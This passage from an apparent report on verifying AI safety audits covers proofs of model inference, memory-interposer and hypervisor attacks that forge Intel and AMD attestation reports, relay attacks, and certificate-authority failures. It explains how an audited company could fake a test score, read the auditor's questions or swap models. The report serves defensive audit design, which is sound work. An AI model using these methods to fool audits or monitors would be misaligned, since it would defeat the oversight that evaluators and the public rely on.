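The two overheads are not directly comparable, because Pogorelec's baseline is a fast commercial-style server and Solberg's is Sable's own software. Both are far below earlier estimates. *DiFR* repeated a calculation that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model, but that calculation assumed a separate proof for every token. zkLLM could prove one pass over 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes.

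Cost is no longer a good objection to using proofs for a single safety test. Solberg puts a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,500 prompts, the number in the Cambridge prototype, would cost about $100. By comparison, the cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* costs $300,000. Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, though, so a company with a secret model would need something more like FlashProve. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, also conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand. They see the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to judge whether the company complied with the rules.

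*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is even closer to a safety verdict. According to Xia and colleagues, it certifies that a committed model achieves a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the work required doesn't depend on how long the model trained. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the method covers took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. But the timings used synthetic numbers instead of real benchmark inputs, so they measure speed and provide little evidence about real scores.

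Proving every answer in a public service would still multiply the computing bill, so a provider would have to prove a random sample. It would first commit to all its answers, so that it couldn't behave well only on the ones it had to prove. In Cankaya's example, which uses the older zkLLM figures, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day and 100 more produce about 11,000 proofs. If every proof passes, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules, which still allows almost five million bad requests a day. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a provider has switched models, but it is unlikely to find the one conversation in which a model helped a terrorist.

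### What the proofs leave to trust

The mathematics is the least worrying part. Solberg calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive proof, under standard assumptions about the hash function. The software is less certain. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match. A second verifier, written in Lean, agreed with the fast one on every test proof, which is reassuring. The code is also public, which matters because Anthropic would be one of the companies under test.

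A bigger problem is that both systems' proofs cover a modified model. Proofs work with whole numbers, while AI companies run their models with rounded decimals, so the designers build a whole-number version. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, the loss on MMLU was at most 1.6 points, so the whole-number version is still quite capable. But refusing a dangerous request can depend on the first few words of the answer, so a safety score for one version may not carry over to the other. The company would have to serve the whole-number model to its customers, or the auditor would have to test both.

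Song proposes proving random pieces of the ordinary computation instead, allowing for rounding. This would remove the need for a substitute model, although the full system has so far run only on small models. The system's default settings would also accept a response in which the provider had replaced just under half of the tokens. Song designed it to catch providers who save money by running something cheaper, and explicitly excludes providers who run the full computation and then make small changes to the output. A company trying to pass a safety test would have every reason to make such changes.

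FlashProve has a related weakness. Solberg notes that if the provider cuts a reply short, it passes as a shorter reply. In a safety test, the missing part could be the dangerous instructions. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but the auditor would still need another way to know where the reply ended. Sable also proves where the reply ended.

Finally, someone has to link the commitment to the model people care about. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights if the model is open, but a customer of a secret model sees only the commitment and again needs the auditor's signature to link it to the tested model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Such proofs would appeal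 to rival states mainly because neither has to trust the other's chips, but the states would still have to agree on who may certify which model a commitment belongs to.

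## Whether the audited company controls the machine

Intel and AMD design enclaves to withstand an operator who controls all the software around them, but they don't promise protection against one who opens the server and attaches something to it. A bank that rents machines from a large cloud company can usually accept that risk, because attackers can't easily get into the data centre. An AI company under audit may own the data centre or employ its staff.

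The main dispute about ending the chain of trust at a chip maker is whether the audited company controls the machine. The case for ending it there assumed that a dishonest operator would need the manufacturer's help to forge a report. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an operator with physical access to one suitable server can forge one without that help, using equipment that costs about as much as a laptop or less.

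### Four attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules and encrypts an enclave's data before sending it there. Anyone who taps the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the modules, should therefore see only encrypted data. In all four attacks, the researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot.

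WireTap and Battering RAM target DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap only listens to the memory bus, while Battering RAM also changes the signals. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the set-up at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. Newer servers use DDR5, and TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes building the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest attack and lists parts costing $159.

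| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Time | Forged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Physical | 45 minutes to extract a key | Yes, on Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Physical, to the motherboard | Acts on a running server, after its start-up checks | Yes, on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | One signature is enough to extract a key | Yes, on Intel SGX and TDX |
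| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Minutes to install | Yes, on Intel TDX |

SGX, Intel's older technology, isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX still depends on it because the Intel enclaves that sign TDX reports run on SGX. Intel (2025) accepts that attackers can reach SGX attestation keys with both DDR4 methods.

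SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* attributes the 45-minute figure for WireTap to the researchers' study. For TEE.fail, Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of it as a three-minute attack, but Chuang and colleagues' own summary gives no time for the whole attack. The difference hardly matters to an audited company, which, unlike an intruder, can spend as long as it likes with its own server.

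### Deterministic encryption and missing freshness

The four attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. The first is that the encryption is deterministic. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice under the same key, the same encrypted text appears on the memory bus both times. An observer can't decrypt that text, but can learn which text stands for which value.

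A dictionary is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message, the software picks a secret random number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, each time fetching one entry from a table it has just filled. An observer who recognises the scrambled entries can see which one the software fetched, and therefore what those bits of *k* were. The published signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

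*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, modulo a public number *n*

where *h* is derived from the message's hash and *d* is the private key. Everything in this equation except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learns *k* can solve for *d*. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key from a single signature in this way. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature that hides the scrambled memory from the hypervisor. The feature controls what software can read, and the interposer reads the wires.

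The second weakness is that the encryption doesn't ensure freshness. Old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell whether it has read the latest version. The DDRop interposer makes a memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor, which then uses the old contents. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may access. When Intel's trusted firmware tried to blank a new table, the interposer dropped those writes, and the table kept entries the researchers had planted earlier. Their virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory.

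Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory cell, which lets the attacker substitute old or misplaced data for what the processor expects. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of both this attack and TEE.fail. Keysight attributes both WireTap and Battering RAM to the lack of integrity and freshness checks.

The version of SGX that Intel sold for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and protected against replayed data, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. Servers needed up to 1 TB, and Intel gave up the stronger protection to cover that much. Intel has since told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Any real repair therefore requires new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to expect soon.

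### A forged report with the highest status

Chuang and colleagues stole the provisioning certification key (PCK), which sits one level above the attestation key in Intel's chain, from a machine that Intel's tables rated "UpToDate", the best possible status. With the PCK they could certify their own attestation keys and use those to sign any SGX or TDX report. Every signature led back to Intel's root, and the status stayed "UpToDate" because the machine was fully patched.

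An AI company that did this could write a report containing the right measurement for the audit program, the hashes of the model and the test, and whatever score it wanted, all without running a test. It could also claim that the audit took place in a well-guarded cloud data centre and sign the report with a key from a second-hand server in its own basement. The data centre's security therefore matters only if the verifier checks which processor the report came from.

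With DDRop, the company could forge an attestation without stealing a key. It would start a doctored audit program that always reports a pass, then overwrite the record of that program's launch measurement with the approved program's measurement. Intel's own software would then sign the false measurement. The registers that Intel provides for software loaded later would probably not expose the fraud, because the company would also control the software that fills them.

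TDX has an optional stronger mode called cryptographic integrity, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say would prevent an attacker from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine. It doesn't prevent attackers from forging the measurement of their own. Most cloud customers mainly need protection against tampering, but an audit verdict needs protection against forgery, because the audited company could forge the measurement of a machine it started itself.

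NVIDIA's attestation doesn't solve this problem, because the verifier depends on the program in the virtual machine to check the GPU. If the report about that program is false, the GPU check can't be trusted either. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, the platform on which the audit framework Cove runs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the work on a GPU with no protection. The relying party would have seen valid evidence from both manufacturers.

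### Attacks on AMD that need only software

A company that uses AMD processors may be able to cheat without opening the server. AMD promises that SEV-SNP will withstand a malicious hypervisor and malicious start-up firmware (the UEFI, often called the BIOS). A group at ETH Zurich has defeated this protection in several ways, mostly by interfering with how data travels inside the chip.

When an AMD server starts, the security co-processor that signs the attestation reports also fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. This table keeps the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde changed the chip's internal routing rules so that the co-processor's entries went somewhere else. The co-processor continued as if it had set up the table. With the table corrupted, the hypervisor could forge attestation reports and switch on debugging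 in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it.

In Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST*, the attacker controls only the hypervisor. The attacker uses it to request a seemingly routine memory operation from the co-processor, after arranging for the result to be written to the chip's control registers. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change those registers, but the co-processor can because it has the highest privileges on the chip. The attack takes 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time. *STALEUS* (2026) describes a third attack, in which the co-processor and the main processor read different versions of the same memory, and the hypervisor uses the mismatch to forge a virtual machine's records.

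The fourth, Mior, became widely known in November 2026. AMD's co-processor apparently reads its table entries back to check them, so the researchers diverted the entries to a graphics card that could return the expected values. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the research group's own page, explains that the start-up checks pass while critical protections remain unset.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What it achieves | AMD's response |
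|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Forged reports; debug access | Firmware fix |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Forged reports; debug access | Acknowledged; two vulnerability numbers |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reading and changing an attested virtual machine | Acknowledged; one vulnerability number |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Forged reports; debug access in all 1,000 attempts | Firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |

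The details of the Mior fix come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), which also reports that the fix for Fabricked does nothing against Mior. Server owners still have to get the December update from their machine's manufacturer and install it, which an audited company that wanted to cheat would not do.

A verifier can deal with this reluctance by refusing reports that show old firmware, because AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys on one generation of servers, EPYC Milan. Somebody with the seed can derive the key for the newest firmware while running something else, so checking the version no longer helps. A cautious relying party should reject reports from Milan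 servers.

Other attacks leave the report genuine and interfere with the program or its data. *StackWarp* describes how a hypervisor can disturb a protected program from a neighbouring processor core, even on fully patched Zen 5 chips. The researchers used this to bypass a password check and gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. An intruder with those rights could presumably change a test score before the program requested a signature. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that lets the host read a virtual machine's data, which could expose the test questions.

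All this looks much worse for AMD than for Intel, but part of the difference may be that outsiders can study AMD's chips more easily. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough code and documentation for them to do the work. The absence of a similar series of attacks on Intel is therefore weak evidence that Intel's chips would resist them.

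### The defence from guarded data centres

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reports that AMD and Intel also called physical attacks out of scope when responding to Battering RAM, and that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the DDR5 method affects several recent generations of the company's server processors, including Xeon 6.

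The argument for this is reasonable. Manufacturers sell these processors mainly for data centres with guards, locked racks and cameras, where an outsider would struggle to attach anything to a motherboard. Resisting every physical attack would make the processors slower or more expensive for customers who don't need the protection. Rezabek and colleagues add that a large cloud company that tampered with its own servers would risk its reputation and future revenue, which are worth far more to it than one customer's data.

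The argument offers only limited reassurance about insiders. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a technician, a contractor or someone in the supply chain could install their interposer in one short visit, after which the attack runs entirely from software. Their board is also harder to notice than earlier equipment. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), previous DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down to suit second-hand lab instruments, while DDRop runs at full speed. Still, a technician who can reach the rack may not control the server's software, so an outsider might face the real obstacle of having to recruit two people.

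If an AI company runs its own audit in its own building, the guards work for the company that the relying party is worried about, so they won't stop it from tampering with the machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in several blockchain services. These services had adopted enclaves so that users wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machine, but the enclaves' manufacturers assume that users trust that person not to open the case.

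A weaker form of the collusion argument still holds. An enclave in the company's own building still obstructs an intruder who breaks in over the network, or a junior employee without access to the hardware. Fraud requires a deliberate physical act (on AMD, at least some unusual work on the hypervisor), which leaves witnesses and perhaps equipment. This is useful because careless mistakes are more common than conspiracies. But an attestation report made on the company's own machine gives very little assurance to a relying party who thinks the company might deliberately lie about a score.

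### Binding a processor to a custodian

Ordinary attestation identifies what is running but not where. Several proposed fixes add an ownership endorsement, a signed statement from an organisation that a particular processor is in its custody. The verifier then accepts reports only from processors whose custodian it trusts. A forger using a key extracted from their own server would fail, because the key's certificate identifies the processor it came from, and no reputable custodian has endorsed that processor.

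| Repair | What the custodian does | Processors | Who can be a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | Asks AMD for a signing key tied to the custodian's name | AMD SEV-SNP | Cloud companies registered with AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | Signs the identifier in the processor's Intel certificate | Intel SGX and TDX | Probably any owner |
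| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | Certifies a separate security module in the server | Intel TDX, in the prototype | Cloud companies |
| TEE Anchor | Signs the processor's identifier with its own certificate authority | Intel, AMD and Arm | Any organisation |

TEE Anchor has the simplest mechanism. In every major make of server processor with enclaves, each chip has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates.

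1. The custodian obtains this evidence from a machine in its possession, checks the signature up to the manufacturer's root, and reads off the identifier.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate, signs that with a key under its own root, and publishes the chain.
3. When a report arrives later, the verifier first checks it in the usual way.
4. The verifier then checks the custodian's chain and compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the evidence. If they differ, it rejects the report.

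The custodian signs the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update. The custodian can also withdraw an endorsement when it sells a machine.

Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, found that the check added about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, or 36% of the time that ordinary verification took on the same machine. On SGX, where a Microsoft service did the ordinary check over the network, it added about 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%. Registering a processor took 6 or 7 milliseconds. (The Arm results come from an emulator, because no production hardware was available.) These delays are negligible for an audit that lasts hours.

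DCEA takes more work because Rezabek and colleagues also use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component outside the enclave that keeps its own record of what the machine started. In a cloud, the TPM may be a physical chip or a virtual one that the cloud company runs. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier compares the TPM's record with the registers in Intel's quote. The two should describe the same start-up on the same physical machine. This check is meant to stop somebody from combining a genuine quote from one server with genuine TPM evidence from another, and Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that it does under their assumptions. If the link to the TPM breaks, the verifier still has ordinary attestation.

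Sakurai objects that a TPM has its own weaknesses and is slow. Getting the evidence takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. This delay matters for a service that checks thousands of connections, but hardly for a single audit. A more serious limitation is that DCEA doesn't currently work on AMD processors, which lack registers for software that loads after launch.

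Each of the four repairs adds a party whom the relying party must trust, and none makes the hardware harder to attack. TEE Anchor's custodian is a certificate authority, with a root certificate, a list of withdrawn certificates and a key that somebody could steal. The relying party has to obtain the root certificate and know whose it is. It also has to trust the custodian to guard its machines, and for that it relies on the custodian's reputation. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the data centre as a disinterested third party.

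The custodian must also have had the machine from the start. Someone who extracts a key before the server reaches the data centre can keep signing with it after the custodian endorses the processor. Sakurai says TEE Anchor does not protect against supply-chain tampering and makes the custodian responsible for procurement. The custodian can reset some of the processor's secrets on arrival, which seems a sensible minimum for any machine used in audits.

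Endorsements also don't protect against Fabricked and similar attacks. The custodian's own hypervisor can tamper with a virtual machine even when the processor is correctly registered and locked in a cage. Clouds that rent out whole servers may have a further problem, because the customer then controls the hypervisor. BREAKFAST and Staleus require only that control, so a company could perhaps forge a report on an AMD server that it rented from a trustworthy custodian, without ever having physical access to it.

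### An audited company as custodian

Google owned the machines in its 2026 pilot with AVERI. If it had used TEE Anchor, the extra certificate would have confirmed that the processor belonged to Google, which everyone already knew. This would have excluded forgeries by outsiders impersonating Google's data centre, but an evaluator of Google's model needed to worry about Google itself. Sakurai's threat model assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the custodian's machines, which is false when the custodian is the company under audit.

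A company with custody of the machine can use these attacks to forge a score or read the auditor's questions. Moving the machine to the auditor's building would let the auditor use the same attacks against the company, because an auditor with an interposer could steal the model by reading its weights. The company would be right to refuse the move even if it thought the auditor honest, since the auditor's building is probably less well guarded than its own.

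The remaining option is for a third party with no stake in the result to control the machine. A rival cloud company might be suitable, if the AI company would trust it with the weights. Many AI developers already rent servers from cloud companies, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in developers that use their clouds, so a relying party should ask about shareholdings before treating the cloud company as neutral. A government institute or a specialised escrow company would have fewer commercial ties, but either would need expensive AI servers and very good physical security.

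Several organisations could also decide together which machines are safe. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a signed register that matches processors to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members witness a machine in person, fit beacons that reveal tampering, and hold a majority vote before the machine goes on the register. Sakurai considers it an advantage that TEE Anchor has no such procedures and lets each organisation decide for itself which machines to endorse. That's a fair point for an ordinary company protecting its own data, but for an audit of the owner, the slow and costly procedure is better because the owner can't complete it alone.

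The auditor could also stay with the machine. If its staff chose a server at random, inspected the memory modules, sealed the case and watched until the test ended, an interposer would be much harder to use. They would still have to rule out a key stolen before they arrived, and they could not see what an AMD hypervisor was doing. The relying party would then be trusting the auditor's vigilance at least as much as Intel's signature.

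### Relay and diversion attacks

Even if the evidence is genuine and comes from a well-guarded machine, the data may go to a different machine. Browsers and other programs encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS. In attested TLS, the server also supplies an attestation report, and the client's software checks it before sending any data. This works only if the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the encrypted connection.

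In a diversion attack, two machines run identical software, so their measurements match. The attacker silently redirects the client's connection from the intended machine to the other, which the attacker can read. The client's checks still pass because they verify which software is running but not which server it is on. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The weakness affected real products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

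In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and the real enclave, accepts the client's connection, presents evidence from the enclave, and reads the request. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker then forwards the request to the genuine service and returns its answer, so nothing seems wrong. A nonce doesn't necessarily help, because the real enclave is running and can include it in a fresh report.

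Gu and colleagues identify two sets of resources, each sufficient for such an attack. Both include the service's credentials, such as the private key behind its website certificate. In the first, the attacker also has a live enclave that passes the client's checks but whose data the attacker can access. In the second, the attacker also has a copy of the secret that the evidence endorses, and can use an ordinary computer. Many designs use one long-lived key as both the credential and the endorsed secret, so a thief who steals that key has everything needed for the second attack.

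An audited company is in a stronger position than the attackers in this research. It controls the network in front of its own service, and if it keeps its website's private key outside the enclave, it already has the credentials that those attackers would have to steal.

Gu and colleagues' repair ties each report to a temporary key that the server generates for that connection, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. They built it for processors from the Chinese company Hygon, and it needs no changes to existing applications. For small requests, it took 57% to 66% less time than an existing method that puts one encrypted connection inside another. The repair protects against the use of copied long-lived keys, but not against an attacker who has a live enclave of the right kind and an interposer, since the temporary key would be genuine and the attacker could still read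 the data.

Sakurai argues that an ownership endorsement covers that case. If trustworthy custodians hold all the machines that pass the check, it doesn't much matter which machine receives the data. This seems right when the custodian is independent, but if the custodian is the audited company, it could have tampered with every machine on the approved list.

How much the attack damages a safety verdict depends on when it happens. After the audit, a company could use a relay to answer customers with a different model while the attestation still identified the audited one. If nobody can forge the reports, the protocol in *Attestable Audits* largely prevents this, because each report covers the model's hash, the prompt and the answer. Reports that covered only the connection would not prevent the substitution.

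In the same protocol, the auditor encrypts the test questions before the audit with a public key from the enclave's report. If that enclave runs on a machine with an interposer, the company can read the questions, train on them, and then take the test on a different machine without tampering. The score would be useless, although every signature on the final verdict would be genuine. The auditor therefore has to check the processor's identifier against a list from a custodian it trusts before sending the first question, because by the time the verdict appears, the company could already have trained on the test.

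## Whether a false signature is noticed and withdrawn

A forged attestation report passes every check when it arrives. The relying party will learn of the forgery only if somebody later notices it and has the power to withdraw the signature. Outsiders have been catching certificate authorities' mistakes for 15 years, so certificate authorities provide the best evidence of how well detection and withdrawal work.

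### False certificates and the people who found them

The intruders at DigiNotar created their false Google certificate on 10 July 2011. DigiNotar discovered the break-in about nine days later but did not tell the public. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a security warning. Chrome showed it because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of the CAs that Google's own sites used. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* puts the attack's scale at roughly 300,000 Iranian IP addresses, and lists weak passwords, outdated software and missing logs among DigiNotar's faults. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it filed for bankruptcy in September. Public detection took seven weeks, and might have taken much longer if the attackers had chosen a company without its own browser.

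Public certificate logs came later, and they helped outsiders catch improper certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, roughly as the logs' designers had hoped. In September 2015 Symantec staff created a test certificate for google.com without asking Google, which found it in the logs within days. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, searched the logs and found about 100 more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google decided that year to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, but didn't finish doing so in Chrome until October 2018, because so many honest websites used them. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

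Ayer still reads the certificate logs. The broken certificates he reports on agwa.name came from 16 CAs in a single week. They had technical faults and were not forgeries, but his reports show that someone competent is checking the logs.

The logs did not lead Cloudflare to notice unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its public service for looking up website names. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a CA called Fina issued twelve of them between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found out only around the start of September 2025, when outsiders told it. Cloudflare offers customers a service that watches the logs, but its monitoring had not raised alerts for certificates that named an IP address instead of a domain. Cloudflare has no evidence that anyone abused the certificates.

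If Cloudflare can miss entries about its best-known address for 18 months, a small AI evaluator could easily do the same. But an evaluator that signs only 20 verdicts a year has an easier check to make, because any verdict beyond those 20 is false.

Sometimes the CA is not at fault, because whoever controls a country-code domain (a national ending such as .uk) can pass a CA's check on any name under it. In October 2026, Google reported counterfeit certificates for major services after attackers had hijacked three of these domains (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*).

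### The eMudhra keys

The worst CA failure of 2026 left no false certificates in the logs. On 17 October, a researcher called Wayne told browser makers that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from the Indian CA eMudhra were compromised. As proof, he had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key.

eMudhra's private keys could be computed from its public keys, so nobody had needed to steal them. On the elliptic curve that eMudhra used, the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point and *d* is the private key. The CA is supposed to pick *d* at random from numbers up to 384 bits long, which leaves far too many candidates to try. All of eMudhra's private keys fitted into a single byte, so an attacker could compute 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on, and match the public key within 255 attempts. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's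 CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, reports recovering all of them this way from public certificates, including the keys 4, 56 and 115.

Anyone could have done this since April 2025, when eMudhra created the certificates. The public notice *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the logs contain no entries for these intermediates for that period. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari require log entries, so attackers could not have used the keys against them. This is probably the best evidence that logs work, because they protected browser users from an unreported flaw for 18 months.

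Many programs other than browsers don't check the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against those programs. This matters for safety verdicts because a company that checks verdicts automatically will probably use a script rather than a browser. The notice lists Go, Node.js and the standard certificate bundle for Python among the software that needed an update, and a programmer would use tools like these to write a verifier.

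The certificates were public the whole time, and a few lines of code could have tested them. In November 2025 a contributor to badkeys, a tool Hanno develops to find insecure keys, suggested checking for very small private keys. Hanno (2026) admits in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that he already had a script that generated keys for values up to 16, and that he regularly scanned every CA certificate in the industry's public database. He didn't put the two together, and eleven more months passed. At least one of eMudhra's yearly audit periods must also have ended before Wayne's report, but an audit of procedures can easily miss an insecure key.

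There had been a smaller warning in July 2024, when eMudhra revoked a certificate because its key was compromised, then issued a new one for the same key a week later. Google's staff noticed in November, according to the incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker. Within ten hours of hearing from Google, eMudhra had found two more such certificates and begun revoking them.

### How quickly a CA loses its trust

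Withdrawal was much faster than detection. According to Mozilla's timeline in Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and Firefox had blocked the certificates by 22:59. Mozilla sends its list of revoked certificates straight to users' browsers, so nobody had to install an update or restart. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that.

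Other software took longer. Jackson advises operators of trust stores that a program needs no change if it reliably checks for revocation and rejects a certificate when it can't confirm the status. Otherwise the operator should block the individual intermediates or consider removing the root above them, though removing the root also cuts off honest websites. On 20 October, Mozilla removed a root from the list it shares with other software. The bug report, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that two Indian government websites would no longer load. Cloudflare was still tracking exploitation attempts and unpatched systems when it published *4 real?* (2026) ten days after the removal.

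On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would leave the public website-certificate business (Greig, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, 2026). That business brought in only about 1% of its revenue (EconoTimes, *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys*, 2026), but eMudhra's shares fell 20% (Free Press Journal, *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*, 2026). Investors evidently thought the damage to its reputation would cost far more than the lost sales, which supports the argument that a CA has a lot to lose.

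Browser makers also act against CAs that are merely careless. DigiCert (2024), a competitor of the CA Entrust, reports that Entrust admitted to more than 26,000 faulty certificates. A few months later, in June 2024, Chrome's team announced that it would not trust Entrust certificates issued after 31 October. The team complained mainly about how slowly Entrust cleaned up. In 2025 Chrome gave two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock, two months' notice. Under the test in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), a CA must offer Chrome's users more value than risk.

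A CA has 24 hours to revoke an individual certificate with a high-risk problem, as an executive at the CA Sectigo notes in Security Magazine, and five days for most other faults. If a CA misses a deadline, the rules of the CCADB, the industry's public database, require it to file a separate incident report and answer questions within a week. When Microsoft's own CA missed the five-day limit, Chrome's team asked on Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* bug page how this could happen, given that Microsoft had described its certificate management as highly automated. Intel seems unlikely to face similar public questioning over a late revocation.

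A certificate for an auditor's signing key would be less well protected than a website's. The closest comparison is a code-signing certificate, which software companies use to sign programs and which CAs don't have to log. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* describes how, in April 2026, attackers sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. From the infected computers, the attackers could act on behalf of customers and obtain code-signing certificates in the customers' names.

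According to VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*, DigiCert found one infected computer on 3 April, the day after the malicious file arrived, but didn't find the second until 14 April. The same article dates the first outside report of a suspicious certificate to 5 April and the last revocation to 17 April. According to OffSeq's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in all and linked 27 of them to the attacker, who had used some to sign malware. Security companies collect malware and check who signed it, so outsiders have a good chance of noticing a false signature, but nobody does this for safety verdicts.

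### Why nobody complains about a forged attestation report

Google could recognise the false google.com certificates because it knew it had not asked for them. Nobody is in that position when an attestation report is forged, because the forger owns the processor and the report contains no one else's name.

Publishing the report in a transparency log, as in *Attestable Audits*, wouldn't help much, because a forged report would look exactly like a genuine one. An auditor reading the log would notice a report on a test it had never supplied, but not if the company had accepted the encrypted test, thrown it away and made up the score.

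If someone discovers that a processor is compromised and reports it to Intel, Intel can add the processor's certificate to its revocation list. Verifiers who download the list will then reject everything the chip signs. But Sakurai warns that the manufacturer may take time to act, so TEE Anchor lets the organisation that has custody of a machine withdraw its own endorsement without waiting for Intel. Checking the custodian's list added less than a millisecond. The list is only useful if the custodian wants to reveal the problem, and an audited company that had forged its own report would not.

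If the flaw is in the firmware, Intel or AMD releases an update and verifiers can refuse reports from machines that lack it, but this is slow. In the 2022 study *SGX.Fail*, Stephan van Schaik and colleagues showed that vulnerable machines had kept a trusted status for months after researchers published the attacks, because manufacturers needed time to distribute the fixes and owners to install them. The study's main example was Secret Network, a blockchain that used Intel's enclaves to keep transactions private. A machine with publicly known flaws could still join and be used to extract the master key to every private transaction on the network.

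Intel now publishes its version tables on two schedules. The "early" tables usually change on the day a flaw becomes public, and the "standard" tables about six weeks later. A verifier that doesn't specify gets the standard tables. That default is reasonable for a bank that doesn't want its servers to fail a check overnight, but someone checking a safety verdict should request the early tables, since an audit can wait for a patched machine.

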